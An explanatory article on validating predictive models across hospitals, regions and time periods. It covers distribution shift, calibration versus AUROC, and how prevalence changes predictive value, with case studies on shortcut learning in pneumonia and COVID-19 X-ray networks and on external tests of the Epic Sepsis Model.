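# Validating models across sites and under stress tests before deployment in medicine, remote sensing and ecology

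## What does a test score measure, and when does it stop holding?

Model validation means testing a predictive model on cases that were not used to build it, to estimate how well it will perform in use. A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that turns measurements into a prediction. Doctors use such models to estimate, for example, the chance that a tumour is malignant. Remote-sensing specialists use them to turn satellite images into maps of crops or forest. Ecologists fit species distribution models, which use climate and terrain to predict where a plant or animal can live.

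In all three fields, people tend to build a model with data from a few sites and then use it at others. A site is a source of data with its own population, instruments and practices, such as a hospital, a region or a survey area. A model that scored well at the sites where it was built often does worse at a new hospital, in a new region or in a later year. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it is later used on. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) put the number of new clinical prediction models at an estimated 10,000 a year and describe tests outside the development setting as still relatively rare.

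### What the score estimates

Developers usually divide their labelled data (cases with a known outcome) into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to monitor training and choose between versions, and keep the test set until the end to compute the score they report. (Despite its name, the validation set is used during development, whereas validating a model means testing it afterwards.) The test set serves its purpose only if it isn't used during development. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that teams often reuse the same data over many rounds of development, so information leaks from the test set into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

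Researchers most often assign records to the training and test sets at random, which is called a random split. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to the habit of calling these sets independent, because both come from the same source even though no patient appears in both.

The reported score rests on an assumption that textbooks abbreviate as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Every case, whether in the training set, the test set or the future, is supposed to be a separate random draw from one probability distribution P. This P covers inputs X and outcomes Y jointly, so it gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Let f be the model, and let the loss L(y, f(x)) be the cost of predicting f(x) when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What a user wants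 to know is the expected loss, the average over all the cases P could produce:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\;L(Y,f(X))$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has all of P. The test score is an estimate of it from n held-out cases:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f(x_i))$$

If the n cases are independent draws from P and the developers fixed f before looking at them, the estimate is right on average, and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A model that errs on 10% of cases under P will usually show an error rate between 8% and 12% on a test set of 1,000. But n has to count independent units. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short stretches of brain recording from 30 people. When the question is how a model will do on a new person, n is 30.

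Now take the model to a site whose cases follow another distribution, Q. The quantity that matters there is R_Q(f), the same average taken over Q, and Q appears nowhere in the estimate above. The gap between the two is

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\sum_{x,y}\bigl(Q(x,y)-P(x,y)\bigr)\,L(y,f(x))$$

If Q equals P, the gap is zero. Otherwise it depends on whether the combinations that become more common at the new site are ones the model gets wrong. For example, if an X-ray model errs on 10% of patients under P, and these are exactly the patients with a metal implant, it will err on every patient at a clinic that treats only people with implants. The original test result was accurate, and more test cases from P would have confirmed it, because they narrow the uncertainty about R_P(f) without changing the gap. Two models with the same R_P(f) can also have very different values of R_Q(f), and a training procedure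 that can return such pairs is underspecified.

With a loss between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one set of cases. Working out that difference takes data from Q, so the bound is of little help in practice. Castro and colleagues write that when nothing constrains the mismatch, performance at the new site "can be arbitrarily poor". *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls meaningful prediction on the new data infeasible without some assumption about the nature of the shift. So anyone who expects a score to carry over is relying on an assumption about how Q differs from P, and it helps to know which one.

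### Three ways a site can differ

The usual classification starts from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y|X)\,P(X)=P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between sites, but the chance of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. Suppose a clinic with older patients adopts a model that estimates heart-disease risk from age and blood pressure. A 75-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk at the new clinic as at the original site, but the new clinic has more 75-year-olds. A model that gave the right probability for every possible input would still be right there. Real models fit best where the training data were dense, so if those data included few old people, any errors the model makes for them will affect more of the new clinic's patients.

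*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also lists differences in scanners and scanning protocols as common causes of covariate shift. This classification seems to me to assume more than it appears to, because a new scanner changes how the same organ turns into pixels, and the same pattern of pixels may no longer go with the same diagnosis. Castro and colleagues use a separate term, acquisition shift, for a change of instrument.

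Label shift is a change in how often the outcome occurs, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. Patients with a disease, for example, look alike at both sites but make up a different share of all patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) note in *Calibration* that university hospitals may treat more patients with a given disease than regional hospitals do. Label shift is also called prevalence shift, prior probability shift or target shift.

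Concept shift (or concept drift) is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). The same 2019 paper on calibration gives an example from fertility treatment. Over about ten years, European clinics moved towards transferring fewer embryos at a time and freezing more for later. A couple's chance of a birth from the treatment may therefore differ from that of a couple with the same age and medical history a decade earlier, but a model fitted to the older records still predicts the older chance. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what such a model is built to estimate.

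Sites rarely differ in only one way. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a brain-tumour model on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, and a clinic runs it on ordinary scans of a younger population. Image quality, brain size and appearance, and the frequency of each tumour type all change. The three kinds of change are best treated as assumptions to state and debate.

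### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

The expected loss is a single number, which is too coarse for many decisions. Medical researchers report several measures, all of which can be defined using the ADNEX model as an example. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX on 894 women, 434 with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one. Their data came from a later study than the ones used to develop the model.

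If the surgeon treats every estimate of 10% or more as an alarm, ADNEX flags 414 of the 434 malignant tumours. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is therefore 95%. It leaves 296 of the 460 benign tumours unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 64%. Raising the 10% threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with an estimate of 10%, for example, about 10 in 100 should have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with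 23% more malignant tumours among the women than the sum of its estimates.

A model can have a high AUROC and still give wrong probabilities, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

A model can rank patients well and still overestimate their risk, which matters when that risk is used to decide treatment. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million British patients. Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing by ranking alone would therefore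 lead to treating nearly twice as many men, many of them because their risk was overestimated.

Testing a model on data from its development source is a poor way to catch this, because the average predicted risk there matches the observed rate almost automatically. The mismatch appears only elsewhere, and its direction is hard to guess. One model for predicting narrowed heart arteries was developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the condition. In Innsbruck 44% did, yet the model's estimates there were too high overall, and also too extreme. The higher frequency alone would have made them too low, so something else about the patients or their measurements must have differed.

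### The same model at 20% and at 2%

Even when a model's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, the probability that an alarm is correct can change greatly with how common the disease is. For example, if a model with both at 0.90 tests 1,000 people at each of two sites, a larger share of its alarms should be correct at the site where the disease is more common.

| Per 1,000 people | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
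|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. With prevalence π (the share of people who have the disease), it equals

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

The model is the same across the columns, but there are a tenth as many sick people to find and more healthy people who could be falsely flagged.

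This is pure label shift, and it makes the probabilities wrong in the same way. By Bayes' rule, each patient's odds of disease are multiplied by the ratio of the prevalence odds, here (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or about 0.08. A patient for whom 50% was the correct estimate at the first site has a true chance of about 7.5% at the second. Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the patients' ranking and the AUROC don't change. If label shift is the only change, the predicted odds can be corrected just as simply, by multiplying them by that factor.

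The same arithmetic applies to real models. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* describes a model that detects multiple myeloma, a bone-marrow cancer, from routine blood tests with a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 93.9%. In the study, 48.1% of patients had myeloma, and 93% of alarms were true. At a prevalence of 5%, typical of a general blood clinic, the projected share of true alarms is 43%, and at 1% it is 13%.

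These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across populations, but they often change. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found, across a large collection of diagnostic studies, that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, likewise describe how a test moved to a lower-prevalence population typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity. A likely reason is that people with the disease tend to be sicker in a specialist clinic, and so easier to identify, while those without it have other complaints that resemble the disease.

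Sensitivity and specificity can change a lot between datasets. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, a detector of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, caught 58.3% of cases at a specificity of 99.3% on one collection of recordings, and 99.2% of cases at a specificity of 89.7% on another. The 16% in the worked example may therefore be too low. If sensitivity fell to 0.80 and specificity rose to 0.95 at the second site, about 25% of alarms would be true, which is still far below 69%. Only data from the second site can establish the actual figure.

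### The ladder of evidence

Researchers can test a model under conditions increasingly close to real use, and each step gives them information that the previous one could not.

- Internal validation uses held-out data from the development source. It shows whether performance reproduces in the same population or came from fitting noise.
- Temporal validation uses later data from the same source, and adds evidence about changes in patients and practice over time.
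- External validation applies the unchanged model to a source that played no part in building it. It adds evidence about other populations, instruments and habits.
- A silent trial runs the model on live cases at the intended site and hides its output from the people making decisions, which adds evidence about the data as they actually arrive there.
- An interventional study lets staff see the output and act on it. It adds the effect on decisions and outcomes.

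Collins and colleagues, like many medical statisticians, count a test on data from a later period as one type of external validation, though usage varies. They also dislike the phrase "validated model", because performance is bound to vary between places and periods and no study can prove a model valid everywhere.

Very few models are tested in impact studies, which Si and colleagues call "concerningly scarce" even for tools already in routine clinical use. Good results in earlier stages of validation are no substitute. In their example, a model that accurately predicts who will develop psychosis may do little for prevention while doctors have few effective preventive treatments.

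## What happened when hospital models were tested in other hospitals?

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had tested whether a neural network for reading X-rays stays accurate at outside hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained pneumonia-detection networks of the same type on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. None of these networks trained on Indiana's images, and no NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and test sets.

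| Training data | AUROC on new patients from the same source | AUROC at the other training hospital | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | n/a | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops in the table are statistically significant. The other two are for the single-hospital networks at Indiana, where only 39 of 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with either a serious drop or none. The networks' predicted probabilities were much less reliable at other hospitals than their rankings were. On a plot of observed against predicted pneumonia, a well-calibrated model gives a line with a slope of about 1. The Mount Sinai network had a slope of 0.047 at NIH, and the NIH network had a slope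 of 10.4 at Mount Sinai.

The jointly trained network had the biggest drop, from an AUROC of 0.931 on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH to 0.815 at Indiana, but the pooled score overstated how well it ranked patients within either hospital. When Zech and colleagues scored it on each hospital separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's, so in nearly three quarters of the pairs of a case and a non-case that determine the pooled AUROC, the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from NIH. A network can rank all of these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. At Indiana, the joint network ranked patients about as well as it had within Mount Sinai, but it could no longer gain anything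 from telling two hospitals apart.

### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because hospitals use different tokens. But removing the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

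Within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, a network could also tell portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered how the network distinguished the departments only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours, with air showing as white.

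They then tested directly whether networks use such clues. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both hospitals pooled | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
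| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score is lowest, and the Indiana score highest, when knowing the hospital doesn't help predict the diagnosis. The Indiana scores are imprecise because there are only 39 cases, so the differences among them matter less than the gap between the internal and Indiana scores. That gap is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

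This experiment demonstrates a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the development data but not elsewhere. The shortcut existed because the hospitals differed in their case mix and in how they defined the outcome. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because the software that extracted them from radiologists' reports counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues could not say how much of the difference in prevalence came from the patients and how much from the labels. They also warn about clues that result from medical practice at every hospital, such as the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on one of these may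 pass an external test and still be of little use.

### COVID-19 models that learned the data source

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of infected patients were scarce, and many teams took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. The hospital an image came from then completely predicted its diagnosis, a more extreme imbalance than in any row of the table above. One of the researchers who examined these models calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school.

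DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. They assembled their first dataset as published studies had, combining 408 COVID-19 images, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their second dataset seemed much less likely to contain shortcuts because it came from one region, Valencia in Spain, but its positives and negatives came from different sets of hospitals and different periods. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. (This presumably means half of the margin above chance, since halving a high AUROC would reduce it to about chance.) Networks trained on the Spanish data had a similar drop when tested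 on the first dataset.

A drop like this could also occur because the datasets define COVID-19 differently. X-rays published as figures in papers probably show clear signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and so included infected people whose lungs looked normal. Even a network that had learned real signs of disease would then do worse in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also remained when they replaced the network with simpler models, which suggests that the choice of architecture did not cause it.

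The team then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the output, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The team also trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would recognise, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders, and the classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the other class.

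The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. The researchers swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image, which now carried the marker typical of positives, and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tend to sit in COVID-19 images, multiplied its odds by about 700. These edits show that the networks could use the markers and shoulder position, but they involve too few images to show how often the networks did.

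This study also weakens the case for relying on external tests alone. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the outside hospitals too, and positive and negative patients were positioned differently in both datasets. So some of the performance the models kept on the Spanish data may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance reflected real signs of disease.

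The damage to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was likely "rare or nonexistent", although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for unclear purposes. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, he and Janizek propose fixing the problem by having every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. Later work suggests that the way people assemble a dataset matters a lot. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, a popular public set that computer scientists had put together, but in none of the three sets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still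 contain other kinds of shortcut, which the study did not look for.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Hospitals were already relying on the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers tested it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells the records software that more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It computes each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

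In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alarm threshold used in the study, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The patient had or later developed sepsis in only 843 of the stays with an alarm, about 12%. The model also did little to help doctors, since only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time and were flagged by the model.

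Much of the gap in the sepsis model's performance seems to come from how sepsis was defined. The model reads records rather than images, so scanner shortcuts play no part. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. The Michigan team used public surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes, but counted the codes only if the patient also had signs of inflammation and organ damage.

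A separate problem was that Epic had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The original model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the model's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 14:00. A test that counts back from 14:00 would count the score as a warning almost four hours early, but the doctor would have learned nothing from it. The Michigan team therefore removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

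The model's performance also depended on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. That points to case mix, but we can't tell how much of the fall in AUROC from 0.76 or more to 0.63 in the Michigan study was due to case mix, because the hospital, the years and the definition of sepsis all changed together. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, so much of the dispute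 concerns what the model should predict. Other outside tests of the same model produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

### How often performance drops

These three cases became well known because they were bad, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that tested 86 image-reading algorithms on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of the 86 (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

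Actual performance could be worse or better than these results suggest. Yu and colleagues could include only algorithms that someone had tested externally and written up, and researchers may be less willing to publish a bad result. The outside datasets were typically smaller than the original ones, so some of the measured changes are noise. An external score can also be too high. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports that the algorithm with the largest gain in the review was tested externally on a public set of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

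Some models still perform well at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues cite a study of networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina, with AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.983 at outside hospitals, though agreement with human experts on individual images ranged from 65.8% to 91.2%, depending on the hospital. For sepsis, the review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) lists a system called TREWS, with an AUROC of 0.97 in internal testing and 0.88 on new patients at five hospitals. That drop of 0.09 is larger than the NIH pneumonia network's drop at Mount Sinai, from 0.750 to 0.695, but TREWS still ranked its patients much better. A hospital choosing a model should care more about how well it performs on new patients elsewhere than about how far its performance dropped.

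### Has the gap narrowed?

Yu and colleagues' review covers papers up to April 2021, so it can't show whether newer imaging models lose less performance at new hospitals. The evidence that training on more hospitals helps is mixed at best. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between external performance and either the size of the development dataset or the number of institutions that contributed to it. In Zech and colleagues' study, training on pooled data from two hospitals gave the best score at Indiana and also the most inflated internal score. According to the introduction to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), extra data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, but more accurately annotated and less biased data can.

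Developers pretrain medical foundation models on large, mixed collections of images or records, then adapt them to particular tasks. These models may learn more reliable signs of disease, but adapting one to a diagnosis usually requires labelled cases. If those cases come from hospitals with very different disease rates, the adapted model can learn to recognise the hospital and use that to predict disease, as the 2018 networks did.

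Epic instead made its model local. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a stricter clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and each health system can tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the site, and the new version did better at every site. The table gives the new version's results, with each site's alarm threshold set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which allows the sites to be compared.

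| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare (Atlanta) | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests of version 2 had given 0.83 to 0.86, so for this model the gap between the vendor's figures and the independent ones has mostly closed. This is progress, but it doesn't show that the model works at a new site without local tuning, because all four systems had tuned version 2 on their own records before switching it on. The researchers say they cannot comment on how it performs without that step. Because the model had changed at each site, this was not fully an external validation.

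The sites still differ a great deal. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught well under 60% with Emory's threshold of 37. The model did better where more of the sepsis began before patients reached the hospital, and worse at the two large referral centres, whose patients were sicker and stayed longer. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. Staff could also see the new model's alarms, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers consider this effect limited because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels.

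A model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When the model was tested on predicting whether sepsis would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to check between 21 and 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one case. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

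## How do random, site-held-out and temporal splits change the estimated accuracy?

A test set may contain new recordings from patients in the training set, new patients, or data from a new hospital or a later year. The score estimates performance on cases that are new in the same way, so the right split depends on what will be new when people use the model. If the test is easier than the intended use, the score will usually be too high.

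Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with small examples that use made-up counts, so the examples show how a mistake inflates a score but not how large the effect usually is.

### Splitting by record or by patient

The simplest design assigns records to training and testing at random, regardless of whom they came from. Baygin and colleagues give an example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people, half of whom have the condition the model should detect. The developers use tenfold cross-validation: they split the 600 recordings into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until every part has served as the test set. The model gets 97.0% right. If they instead hold out all 20 recordings from one person at a time, it gets 71.0%. Recordings from one person resemble each other and all carry the same diagnosis, so under the first design a model can do well by recognising the person.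 In a similar example, 200 patients contribute scans of both eyes. Accuracy is 95.0% when a patient's two eyes can fall on opposite sides of the split, and 81.5% when they stay together.

For some uses the same person belongs in both sets. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study that tries to detect emotions from the pulse signal of a wearable sensor, uses two splits. One holds out a participant at a time, which estimates performance for somebody who has just started wearing the device. The other divides each participant's data by whole days, which suits a wearer whose earlier data the developers can train on. Neither assigns short windows of signal at random, because two windows recorded within a minute of each other are nearly the same case. (Neighbouring pixels cause the same trouble for people who make maps.)

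A model that will diagnose new patients should be tested with a split that keeps all of a patient's data on one side. Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, predict changes to antibiotic treatment for each day a child spends in intensive care, and put all of a child's stays into the same set. This prevents one patient's records from leaking between sets, but every hospital and every year still appears in both, so the score estimates accuracy for new patients at the same hospitals in the same years. A network that uses the hospital's side marker on an X-ray, as Zech and colleagues' networks could, would still benefit from it under a patient-level split.

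Patient-level random splits remain common, partly because they are what the tools provide. *SurvBench* (2025), software that prepares four hospital databases for research, offers only this kind. Its documentation recommends a time-based split when performance in later years is the main concern, but leaves adding it to future work.

### Holding out a site

In a leave-one-site-out design, developers train a model on all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat until each site has been the test site. Medical statisticians also call this internal-external cross-validation. It estimates performance at a site that contributed no training data.

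Baygin and colleagues' example has three medical centres with 200 examinations each, half of them positive. Differences between the centres' devices shift several of the 40 measurements that the model uses. Ordinary tenfold cross-validation, which mixes the centres, gives an accuracy of 93.0%. Holding out each centre in turn gives 89%, 80% and 61%, or 76.7% when the predictions are pooled. At the third centre, the model detects 57 of the 100 positive cases and correctly classifies 65 of the 100 negative ones, which is not far from chance and could not be inferred from either the 93.0% or the pooled 76.7%.

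A held-out site no longer provides an independent test once developers use its results to make choices. Suppose they test fifty candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, on the same 200 cases. If the fifty scores vary independently, the highest will average 91.2% by luck alone. In the constructed example, the winner scored 92.0% on the test set used for choosing and 86.0% on 200 unseen cases. Choosing among candidates by their scores at a held-out hospital inflates estimated accuracy in the same way. To avoid this, developers can hold out one of the training sites for choosing a model, then run the chosen model once on the outer test site.

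Less obvious steps can also leak information from the test set. Developers often rescale each measurement using its mean and standard deviation. In another constructed example, computing these from all the data, including the test cases, raised estimated accuracy from 82.5% to 88.3%, although the rescaling used no diagnoses. Choosing input variables before splitting can inflate the estimate far more. With 60 cases, random labels and 10,000 columns of noise, a model built this way scored 93.3%. Choosing the variables separately within each training set reduced the score to 51.7%, about chance.

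### Predicting the score at a fourth site

A hospital that did not take part will want to know what the three centre scores imply for its own patients. If the scores vary between centres roughly in a bell curve, and the new centre is like a random draw from the same population of centres, a 95% prediction interval for its score is

$$\bar y \pm t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

Here k is the number of sites, ȳ the mean of their scores and s the standard deviation. The 1 under the root accounts for the new site's deviation from the mean, and the 1/k for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are fewer sites from which to estimate s. For 89, 80 and 61, the mean is 76.7, s is 14.3 and t is 4.30, so the interval is 76.7 ± 71 points. It runs from 6% to 148%, so it excludes only accuracies below 6%. Redoing the calculation on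 a scale that cannot pass 100% gives an interval from 6% to 99.6%.

Baygin and colleagues advise against using t intervals with so few centres, and instead report the observed range of 61% to 89%. This range is not a reliable forecast, because if the fourth centre is a random draw from the same population, its score has an even chance of falling outside the range and a one in four chance of falling below 61%.

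Testing more patients from the same three centres would barely narrow the interval for a fourth. The model was right on 460 of the 600 examinations, which gives an accuracy of 76.7% ± 3.4 points if they are treated as independent draws. With ten times as many patients, that margin would shrink to about one point, but the interval for a fourth centre would still be about ± 70. Only adding sites would narrow it much, and only up to a point. The table assumes that the standard deviation between sites stays at 14.3.

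| Sites tested | 95% margin for the average across all such sites | 95% margin for one new site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±36 points | ±71 points |
| 5 | ±18 | ±43 |
| 10 | ±10 | ±34 |
| 30 | ±5 | ±30 |

The last column can't fall below about ±28 because the sites themselves vary this much. Testing more sites measures that variation more precisely but doesn't reduce it.

The usual way to combine results from several sites is random-effects pooling. It treats the score at site i as

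$$y_i=\mu+u_i+e_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\tau^2),\qquad e_i\sim N(0,v_i)$$

where μ is the average over the population of sites, u is the site's true deviation from that average, and e is the error from having tested only some of its patients. The analyst estimates τ², the variance between sites, by removing from the observed variance the part that sampling error explains, and then weights each site by 1/(v + τ²). In the example, sampling error accounts for standard deviations of only 2 to 3.5 points per centre, so τ is about 14.0 and the three centres get nearly equal weight. The pooled accuracy is 76.8%, with a standard error of about 8 points.

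Setting τ to zero, which assumes that all centres share one true accuracy, gives 80.6% ± 3 points. This estimate is higher because scores near 100% have less sampling error, so the best centre gets the most weight. The ±3-point margin is much too narrow, because the centres differ by far more than sampling error can explain.

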